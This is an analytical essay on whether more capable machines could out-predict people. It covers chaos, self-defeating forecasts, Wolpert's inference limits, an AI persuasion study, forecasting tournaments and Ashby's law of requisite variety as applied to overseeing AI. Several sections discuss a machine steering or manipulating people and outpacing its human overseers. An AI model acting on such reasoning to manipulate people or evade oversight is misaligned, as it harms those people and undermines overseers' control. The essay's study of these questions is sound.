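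## Could a more capable machine predict people better than they can predict it?

Professional Go players lose to programs whose moves they often can't foresee. Step 11 of the argument extends this to behaviour in general: a machine with a wider range than people could predict them better than they could predict it. But greater capability doesn't guarantee this, because some limits on forecasting apply to every forecaster, and people can examine a program in ways that no program can examine a person.

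### How errors grow in a chaotic system

A system is *chaotic* if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times its original size. The forecast lasts ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. A rival who measures the starting state 1,000 times more accurately gets only ten more days, and one who measures it a million times more accurately gets 20. In general, if the error starts at $\varepsilon$, doubles in a time $\tau$ and ruins the forecast when it reaches $L$, the forecast lasts for

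$$T=\tau\log_2\frac{L}{\varepsilon}.$$

Each extra day therefore requires twice the accuracy.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with a simple rule: take a number, square it, subtract 1.9, and repeat once a second. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then about 0.82, and the sequence never settles into a pattern. If the number is a position in metres and the first measurement is off by a ten-billionth of a metre, about the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately extends the forecast to 74 seconds, so the error doubles roughly every 1.25 seconds. Even a measurement as fine as the Planck length, which physicists often treat as the smallest meaningful distance, would make the forecast last only about three times as long as the original 49 seconds. Although chaos rules out a detailed forecast, anyone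 can still predict that the number will stay between −2 and 2.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes too far in concluding that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. Most failed forecasts of human behaviour fail for reasons other than atomic measurement errors. Many fail because of missing information, which a machine might be able to get. A small advantage can also be decisive. By the paper's estimate, a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent only 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games.

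### Does chaos make people unpredictable?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) apply the argument to brains. They define a superintelligence as something that has as much thinking power as we like but still obeys the laws of physics. It couldn't measure anything perfectly, so it couldn't forecast a chaotic system for long. Weather simulations become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days, and Heninger and Johnson expect similar limits for some human behaviour.

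Heninger and Johnson's evidence for chaos is strongest in small parts of the brain. Single neurons and small networks of neurons behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, or whether uncertainty about atoms grows until it affects behaviour or dies out. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of behaviour inherently unpredictable. If so, they argue, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't always tell how they would respond.

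Chaotic neurons don't necessarily produce chaotic behaviour, because people correct many small differences. A commuter who wakes three minutes late can walk faster and still catch her usual train, so the difference disappears instead of doubling. But if she can't decide between two equally attractive jobs, a small difference in what she happens to remember may determine which one she takes and change the next ten years of her life. This fits the finding that forecasters predict daily routines well and life outcomes badly, though missing information could also explain that. To calculate how far ahead anyone could forecast a person's behaviour, we would need to know how quickly errors in the forecast double, and nobody seems to have measured that.

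Averages may be predictable even when details are not. A climate scientist can say that July will be warmer than January without forecasting any day's weather. Heninger and Johnson note two exceptions. The averages of some chaotic systems change unpredictably, and other systems can settle into any of several patterns depending on how they start. A chance meeting that leads someone to emigrate may similarly shift her life into a new pattern, and a forecaster who relies on her old habits will then be wrong about nearly everything.

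### Steering instead of forecasting

Chaos limits people as well as machines, and people still plan successfully. So chaos alone doesn't show that machines have little room to improve on people. Machines would have little room to improve only if people had already found nearly all the regularities that would help them plan, which is much harder to believe.

Someone who can act on a system also needs to predict less than someone who can only watch it. In the LessWrong discussion *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter points out that people deal with the weather partly by preparing for different conditions, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where it is easy to control. Another says that chaos can help someone who acts, because a tiny push now has a large effect later.

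Steering something can be much easier than predicting it. Suppose a ball starts within one unit of a target, on either side, and its distance from the target doubles every day. After a day it is within two units, and someone who checks which side it is on can push it one unit back, so that it is within one unit again. That takes one yes-or-no observation, or 1 bit, a day, and it can keep the ball near the target indefinitely. Someone who couldn't intervene, but wanted the ball to be within one unit of the target after ten days, would have to place it 1,024 times more accurately at the start, which takes 10 extra bits. The person steering also needs 10 bits over ten days, but can collect them one day at a time.

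But steering a person works only while it continues. Another commenter in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues that a machine that had to keep correcting a person's course would lose its influence if the person went on a nature retreat. Friends and rivals also counteract the machine's influence, and they may see the person more often than it does. A machine could therefore influence someone a good deal without a long-range forecast if it were in daily contact with them. If it got only one message through, it would need a very good forecast or a lot of luck.

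### A forecast that reaches its subject

The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay described a different limit in 1960. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of a diner's brain that she will order soup. If he tells her, she acquires a new belief, so her brain is no longer in the state he studied. He could account for the effect of telling her, but if she disbelieved the forecast, his calculation would again start from the wrong state. MacKay concluded that, before she decides, she is not bound to accept any forecast of her choice as settled.

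The problem is worst when the person is contrary. If the diner always orders whatever the scientist says she won't, any prediction he announces will be wrong. He can still be right if he writes his prediction down and doesn't show her. Fink makes a similar distinction in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. An outside observer with perfect physical knowledge might be able to predict a decision, but the person making it can't know the result beforehand, because then there would be nothing left to decide.

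Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published election forecast can be right even when voters react to it. Suppose that forecasting a vote of $p$ per cent for a party leads to an actual vote of $70-0.4p$ per cent. A forecast of 60 produces 46, and a forecast of 40 produces 54, but a forecast of 50 produces 50. The diner's case has no such solution because there is no option between soup and fish. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert also rejects the general claim that a forecast can't allow for its subject's reaction to it, since engineers already have methods for controlling systems that react to forecasts.

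MacKay's limit gives people no advantage over machines, because it applies to machines too. A simple program can read a forecast of its own answer and give the other answer, much like the second machine that Turing designed to prove the first wrong. People also cannot defy a forecast they never hear, and an advertiser that predicts who will buy a product has no reason to tell them.

### Can two predictors each predict the other?

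Wolpert asks what any predictor could guarantee, whatever its speed, memory or programming. His *inference device* is anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, such as a scientist with a computer. Let $u$ be a possible history of the universe, $X(u)$ the way the device is set up in that history and $Y(u)$ its answer. The device can infer a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ such that

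$$X(u)=x\;\Rightarrow\;\big(Y(u)=\text{yes}\iff\Gamma(u)=\gamma\big).$$

For each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer about whether the quantity has that value. A forecaster can infer tomorrow's weather in this sense if she can always say correctly whether it will be the type of weather someone asks about, whichever type that is.

No device can infer everything. Suppose someone asks a device whether its answer to this question will be no. Both yes and no would be wrong. A faster computer doesn't help, nor does giving the device the correct answer beforehand. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of everything in nature and could calculate the whole future. Wolpert used this limit to argue that Laplace was partly wrong, because even in a deterministic universe, an intelligence that is part of the universe can't correctly answer every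 question about it.

Wolpert also proved that two devices can't each infer the other, provided that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example with two people, Bob and Alice. In a simplified version, someone asks Bob "Is Alice answering yes?" and asks Alice "Is Bob answering no?" There are four possible pairs of answers:

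| Bob's answer | Alice's answer | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bob |
| Yes | No | Alice |
| No | Yes | Alice |
| No | No | Bob |

Exactly one of them is right in every case, however clever they both are.

The theorem allows prediction to be one-sided. A woman who can see a thermostat's setting and the room temperature can always tell whether the heater will come on, while the thermostat can infer almost nothing about her. In any group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others, but that one need not be the most capable, and there may be none. The theorem also applies only to guaranteed answers, so two people who know each other well may still each guess right nine times out of ten. It therefore doesn't support step 11, though it does rule out people and machines all predicting one another infallibly.

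### Persuasion and forecasting in practice

Perfect prediction is therefore impossible for both machines and people, but machines could still be much better than people at influencing others or forecasting events. The best evidence so far concerns influence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 19,000 text conversations with about 6,900 people. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either a language model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, so that the researchers could measure how much of the change came from persuasion.

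| Persuaders | Number | Increase in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| Language models | 6 | about 13 |

The debaters had several advantages. They included four world champions, voted on which proposals to use, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching sessions they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared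 with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more, so these results don't show that it could predict people better than the debaters could. It produced replies of about 294 words in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuasiveness closely tracked the number of claims, more so than the number of accurate claims. The debaters' main handicap was thus how slowly they wrote, and writing is one of the narrowest channels people have.

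The effects also faded, as the argument about continued steering would suggest. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared for both. The effects of repeated conversations might last longer, but the study didn't test them. It also didn't test face-to-face persuasion or persuasion by friends and doctors whom people already trust.

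Forecasting tournaments test prediction more directly, though they mostly cover public events rather than what a particular person will do. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute compared language models with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. It scored them on the average squared difference between their probabilities and what happened, adjusted for question difficulty, so lower scores were better. The superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Someone who always gave the actual outcome a probability of 72 per cent would score about the same as the superforecasters, and someone who always gave it 68 per cent would score about the same as GPT-4.5. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap around the end of 2026 if it continued. Much stronger models have come out since, so the best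 models may already match or beat the superforecasters.

### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

The American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge encountered the other half of step 11 when he proposed a story about a person with greatly increased intelligence. His editor, John W. Campbell, told him that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author would have to be as clever as the character to know exactly what the character would do in every situation.

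Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this idea under the name *Vingean uncertainty*. A chess player cannot always predict a much stronger player's next move, since otherwise she could play that move herself and be just as strong. But she can be nearly certain that she will lose. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1,600 can expect to score about one point in 100 games against a player rated 2,400.

Yudkowsky also used a thought experiment to explain this confidence. Suppose a spectator writes down the probability of each move a grandmaster might play, and a machine then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. If the spectator has judged the probabilities well, they describe the grandmaster's moves as accurately as the machine's. But she should expect the grandmaster to beat a good player and the machine to lose, because the machine will sooner or later pick a blunder. She is confident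 in the grandmaster because she knows that he wants to win and is good at it.

Ashby's regulators are similar. Someone in a well air-conditioned room can predict the temperature without knowing when the compressor will next switch on, but only if they know the thermostat setting. A father playing chess with his small daughter may be trying to lose, and a spectator who assumes he wants to win will confidently predict the wrong result. People likewise need to know what a more capable machine is trying to do in order to predict what it will achieve.

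Vinge's point still allows a weaker player to predict some of a stronger player's moves. Even a beginner can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. In the chess data, a program trained on human games predicted strong players' moves slightly better than weak players' moves.

### What people can do with a program

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a stronger claim in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He argues that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a more intelligent system will do to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. His proof runs roughly as follows:

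1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict all of a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

This proves very little about how unpredictable the machine is, since a person who predicted all but one of its decisions would satisfy the conclusion. Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance. It is also doubtful that a person who can predict the machine must be equally intelligent, if people can use tools. Someone who runs a copy of a chess program can predict its next move exactly without becoming a better player. Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the copy now count as one intelligent system, but she can still predict the move.

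People have an advantage over machines here because they can save a program's exact state, run it again with a small change to the input, and compare the results. They can also run it thousands of times to estimate how often it does something rare. If a program misbehaved once in every 1,000 runs on average, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 3,000 independent runs. Nobody can do this with a person. Park and colleagues could ask their participants the same questions two weeks later, but they couldn't return them to the state they were in the first time.

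Repeated runs show only what a program does with the inputs that people try. A chatbot may receive any of $10^{30}$ possible ten-word messages, and its users will send some that nobody tested. If a program reacts to live events, running a copy to predict its behavior may require a forecast of those events. Some programs also produce different outputs from the same input. When many processors add numbers in a different order, rounding can change the total slightly, which is occasionally enough to change the next word a language model produces and then everything after it. Turing also proved that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, so no shortcut for predicting programs always works.

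People can also inspect a program's parameters, but that doesn't mean they understand them. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters, and reading one every second would take about 32,000 years. Researchers can use other programs to look for patterns, and they understand some of what they find. So people have nearly complete access to the machine but limited ability to interpret it, while a more capable machine would be better at interpreting people but have less access to them. It isn't clear in general whether access or the ability to interpret matters more. A person would have neither advantage if a machine could study their every message and purchase while the company that owned it kept the program secret.

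### Can people oversee a machine with more variety?

People don't need to predict everything a machine does if they can correct the results in time, just as a thermostat doesn't need a weather forecast. But even this kind of control seems at risk under the law of requisite variety, which holds that a regulator needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the disturbances it has to counter. People can process only a limited amount of information, while engineers can keep giving machines more possible actions. If the law applies here, machines must eventually be able to do more than their overseers can counter.

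A language model can write about as fast as forty fast typists. If every bit of its output were a separate disturbance that needed its own correction, one copy would need about 40 overseers, and a thousand copies would need about 40,000.

However, most differences in a machine's behaviour don't matter to its overseers. Suppose a bank uses a model to write letters and cares only that none of them promises a loan to someone who can't repay it. A letter could be worded in countless ways, but the bank only needs to know whether it is acceptable. If one letter in 1,000 is unacceptable, each letter carries only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty that matters to the bank. Ashby's constant $K$ allows for this because it covers disturbances that don't affect the outcome.

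This reply fits the definition of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which says that people are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person can therefore stay in control of what she cares about, such as having enough to eat, without controlling everything a machine does. By the same definition, people could lose control if machines disrupted their food supply, even if no machine gained control of anything.

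But a task can be hard even when the measured uncertainty is low. To tell whether a letter is acceptable, someone may have to read all of it and look up the customer's accounts, and the law doesn't measure that work. Having more possible responses also doesn't help if a machine's harmful actions look just like its harmless ones.

Overseers can also limit what the machine can do. A program that can only recommend one of four medicines has 2 bits of variety, however many parameters it uses to choose, and a pharmacist can prepare for all four. But the law also applies to the machine's own work. If patients have sixteen kinds of illness that each need a different medicine, a program with four can't treat them all properly. People therefore have to allow a machine more variety if they want it to solve more varied problems. The limit also fails if the program can email the hospital's staff, because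 it then has many more ways to affect patients than recommending one of four medicines.

Overseers don't have to rely on one person's unaided capacity. A company can employ more people, divide the work between them, and use machines to filter what they see. As with Ashby's teams, this works only if the people and machines are well organised. A director who has to read every report may cope with a few important decisions, but not with thousands of urgent cases that each need a different decision.

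Speed matters as well as the number of possible responses. Chin and colleagues' account of requisite variety includes both how much power a system has and how often it can intervene. Suppose a trading program makes 1,000 trades a second and its supervisor needs two seconds to press the stop button. She has the right response, but the program will make 2,000 more trades before she can carry it out. A simpler program that automatically stops trading after a fixed loss could respond in time, even though it has only two possible actions.

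Using one machine to check another raises the question of who checks the checker. The arrangement helps most when checking is much simpler than the original task. A mathematician who lets a computer check the steps of a Lean proof only has to check that the statement is the one she wanted proved. Even that check can go wrong, as it did with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.
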